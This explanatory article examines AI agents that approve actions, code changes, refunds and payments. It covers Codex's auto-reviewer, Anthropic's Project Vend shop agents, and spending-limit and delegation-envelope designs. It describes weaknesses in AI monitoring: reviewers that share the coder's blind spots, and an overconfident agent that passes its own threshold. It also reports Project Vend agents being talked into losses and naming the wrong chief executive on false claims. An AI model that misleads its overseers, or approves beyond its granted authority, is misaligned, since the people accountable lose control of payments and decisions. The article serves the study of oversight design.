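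Some companies may have an AI approver that nobody there decided to adopt. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans for users who had not chosen a setting. These users received a notice. An administrator can set a different default for the whole organization and would be a sensible person to hold accountable, but only if the company gives them that responsibility.

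### OpenAI's reviewer and code changes

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, after a denial the coding agent must find a much safer method or ask the user. In an account of its safety practices, OpenAI says that in its own work the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorization.

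OpenAI reports that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often when an AI reviewer handles its requests, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of them. Anthropic treats its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many of them approve requests without reading them. But a high approval rate can't establish that people or AI reviewers are approving carelessly, because most requests may deserve approval.

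Approving a finished code change is a larger decision than approving a command. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) says that an OpenAI model reviews every code change inside the company and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. Developers can react only to the comments they see, so this figure does not measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. The reviewer and the agent that writes the code are also part of the same Codex model, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

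AI review is one of several checks at OpenAI, and a review is not necessarily the approval that releases a code change. But it is becoming impractical for people to read every change carefully. Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

### An AI chief executive approves refunds

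Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent called Claudius that ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into selling products at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs appointed another AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash told Claudius that "all financial decisions require CEO approval." Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so a human had final approval over purchases.

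Discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, and the number of free items halved. But Cash denied more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, so it must have approved more than 800. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One full refund on a $10 item costs as much revenue as five 20% discounts, so some of the apparent restraint may not have helped the shop.

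The shop started to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite Cash. It gives more credit to procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

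When the staff voted on a name for the new chief executive, one employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then seemed to confuse naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had won the post. The project's human overseers had to step in and give it to Cash, as they had planned. An ordinary company's payment system would check the approver's login rather than rely on a subordinate's beliefs about who can approve a payment.

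Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the project, so nobody can separate Cash's effect from the effects of those changes. The models also date from 2025, and many of the customers enjoyed trying to trick them. The figures don't measure how many refunds the customers deserved, which a company would most need to know before giving an agent power over refunds.

### Invoices, expenses and insurance claims

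PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about agents that can create suppliers, approve their invoices and release the payments, because one account would then hold powers that companies normally separate. Wiles and colleagues describe a safer arrangement in which a hypothetical agent called Heath Ledger matches invoices to orders, asks for missing documents and schedules routine invoices for payment, but a human manager must sign off before the money leaves. They also mention that the bank BNY Mellon reports having "digital employees" on its payments team, but this does not establish what those agents can approve.

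In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?*, an interview with Adam Mills (2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer explains that insurers can let an agent process routine claims automatically and send unusual ones to a person. Wehmeyer runs Taktile, which sells software for such decisions. He says banks and insurers often start with a few simple kinds of case and add more as the agent proves accurate. They can test the agent beforehand on old cases whose correct outcome they know.

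Wehmeyer gives no error figures, but he warns that a company can automate more decisions while paying more claims it should have refused. He recommends tracking how often people correct the agent. A low correction rate could mean that the agent is accurate, or that the reviewers barely look, like Cigna's doctors. Planting a few false claims would help a company tell the difference.

Companies could test agents on expense claims in the same way. Until they publish results, buyers have no good public estimate of how many bad invoices or expense claims an AI agent will approve.

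### Agents on the organization chart

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reported that companies were putting AI agents on their organization charts, and that managers there caught fewer errors in work they attributed to an AI employee. The finding about errors came from the experiment by Wiles and colleagues with ALEX-3, the supposed AI employee. About 1,200 managers answered the first survey, and PYMNTS gives that figure as the number who took part in the experiment. Only 857 completed it about a week later, and the researchers excluded 44 of those for failing an attention check.

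The word "employee" probably didn't cause the fall in accuracy on its own, because accuracy didn't fall in a similar way among managers who thought a human employee had written the drafts. One manager told the researchers that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

Calling AI an "employee" did not make managers want to give it more authority or adopt it more widely, so a company may gain little from the label. In the AI tool group, only 33% of managers were comfortable with having AI agents on the org chart, while 57% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee. The software company Lattice had already met some of this resistance. It announced AI "employees" in 2024 and withdrew some of their "rights" after criticism, according to Fortune.

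In the comparison group, 98% of managers requested another reviewer when the request was free, but only 45% did when an unnecessary request reduced their pay. An AI reviewer would be nearly free, so managers might send it everything and then rely on its answer.

### The dispute of November 2026

The companies that sell these agents disagree publicly about how much authority AI should have. On 25 November, Madison Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge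 of many decisions even if AI would make them better.

Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

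Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said AI must stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its report. Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car or writing software. Madison Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) writes in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism.

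Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a mode in their coding agents in which an AI system approves actions that the user would otherwise have approved. This supports Amodei's point about products, though he has a commercial interest in playing down the differences between companies. It also makes what Anthropic says about human oversight less distinctive.

His distinction between governing and doing a task is also less clear inside a company. Matching an invoice to an order is a task, but approving a dismissal, which may involve much the same software, gives the AI power over someone who never agreed to it. The executives' published remarks don't settle whether an AI agent should have that power.

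### Limits the agent can't change

A written instruction not to spend more than $10,000 works only if the agent follows it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment system that enforces such limits outside the agent. Its writers are executives of ChainIT, which designed the system, and the paper explains how the system should work but is not evidence that it prevents fraud.

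In the design, every agent has its own registered identity and a cryptographic key for signing requests. A registered agent has no authority until a person grants it a narrower version of their own. The record of the grant identifies that person and lists the permitted payees, spending limits and dates. The system checks the grant again at every payment, so if the company has revoked it, the agent's signature is still genuine but no longer releases any money.

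The named grantor, or sponsor, would be an obvious person to hold accountable for an AI system's approvals. California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to Vogel (2026, *EqualAI CEO*), who runs EqualAI, a group that promotes responsible AI governance. But companies must still decide which of their employees will answer for the system's approvals.

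Spending caps can fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose an agent has a daily cap of $50,000 and has already spent $45,000. If two requests for $4,000 arrive at once, the system may check each against the remaining $5,000 and approve both, bringing the total to $53,000. ChainIT's system would reserve $4,000 for the first request before checking the second, which would then fail.

Human approvals also need protection. The system converts the details of a payment into a digest, a code that changes if anyone alters the amount or the bank account. The person approves that digest, and a single-use credential then releases only that payment. This would stop someone from swapping the account after a manager had approved the payment. It wouldn't have stopped the $8,000 fraud, because the false account was on the invoice from the start. However, the design also requires human approval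 for any change of destination, which would have given a person a chance to stop the fraud.

Revocation helps only after somebody notices a problem. Vogel cites a security firm's list of 59 incidents since July 2025, of which security controls detected only 11. The median incident took 70 days to discover. A grant of authority that expires after 30 days limits the damage even if nobody notices the problem, provided that renewal is not automatic. Revocation must also take effect immediately. Vogel mentions a tester who received a summary of her inbox from Instinct, a personal AI assistant, hours after disconnecting her account.

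### The delegation envelope

A $10,000 cap treats every smaller payment alike, however doubtful it looks. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a more flexible boundary called a delegation envelope. Their simplest version lets an agent take an action a if it meets four conditions:

- σ: it is what the person asked for.
- ε: it rests on permitted, up-to-date evidence.
- π: it follows the required procedure.
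- ι: the agent has the authority to do it.

In one example, an agent rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It can act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra fare is at most $200. Even then, it only places a hold on the fare, which it can release later. It must ask a person about an international flight.

An agent often can't be certain that all four conditions hold. In the second version, it can therefore act if

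Pr(σ, ε, π and ι all hold) ≥ α(R(a)).

R(a) is the severity of the action, and α is the confidence required, which never falls as severity rises. Armesto and Kolb leave the values of α open, but a company could calculate them from its costs. Suppose a wrong approval costs L dollars, and a human check costs c dollars and always catches the mistake. If the agent is right with probability p, automatic approval costs (1 − p)L on average, which is cheaper than the check when p is greater than 1 − c/L.

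| Decision | Loss if wrong (L) | Cost of a human check (c) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $50 | $5 | 90% |
| Small invoice | $500 | $10 | 98% |
| Large invoice | $8,000 | $10 | 99.875% |

Suppose the agent is certain that it has the authority to approve the fraudulent $8,000 invoice and that it has followed the procedure. It is 99.9% sure that the company ordered the goods and 99.5% sure that the bank account is genuine. If these estimates are independent, its overall confidence is about 99.4%. At that confidence, it would pay a $500 invoice but send the $8,000 one to a human, even though it had not noticed the fraud.

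The method fails if the agent is overconfident. An agent that was 99.99% sure of both facts would pay the fraudster. To be reasonably sure that the agent's errors stay below 0.125%, a company would have to check about 2,400 payments in which the agent had been this confident and find no mistakes. Few companies make that many large payments to new accounts. A fixed rule that sends every new account to a person is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate. The company, rather than the agent, should also calculate the severity from the amount and how easily it could recover the money, so that the agent can't lower its own threshold.

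Armesto and Kolb add that several permitted steps can amount to something forbidden. An agent might have permission to update a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier, but a company would not want it to do both without a check in between. The envelope must therefore cover sequences of actions as well as single ones.

The envelope is only a concept, with suggestions for testing it. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted or rejected code patches, summarised in *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a software developer's blog post. In one version, an ordinary program outside the language model applied a threshold based on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake. When both kinds carried the same loss, the system accepted 58–68% of patches and reduced the average loss.

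When accepting a bad patch was treated as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the same arithmetic required about 91% confidence to accept a patch, and every version of the system rejected everything. According to the blog post, this was correct because the reviewers couldn't tell good patches from bad ones well enough. A mistaken $8,000 payment costs 800 times as much as a ten-minute phone call, so if a company based its threshold on those costs, its agent might ask a human to review nearly every payment to a new account.
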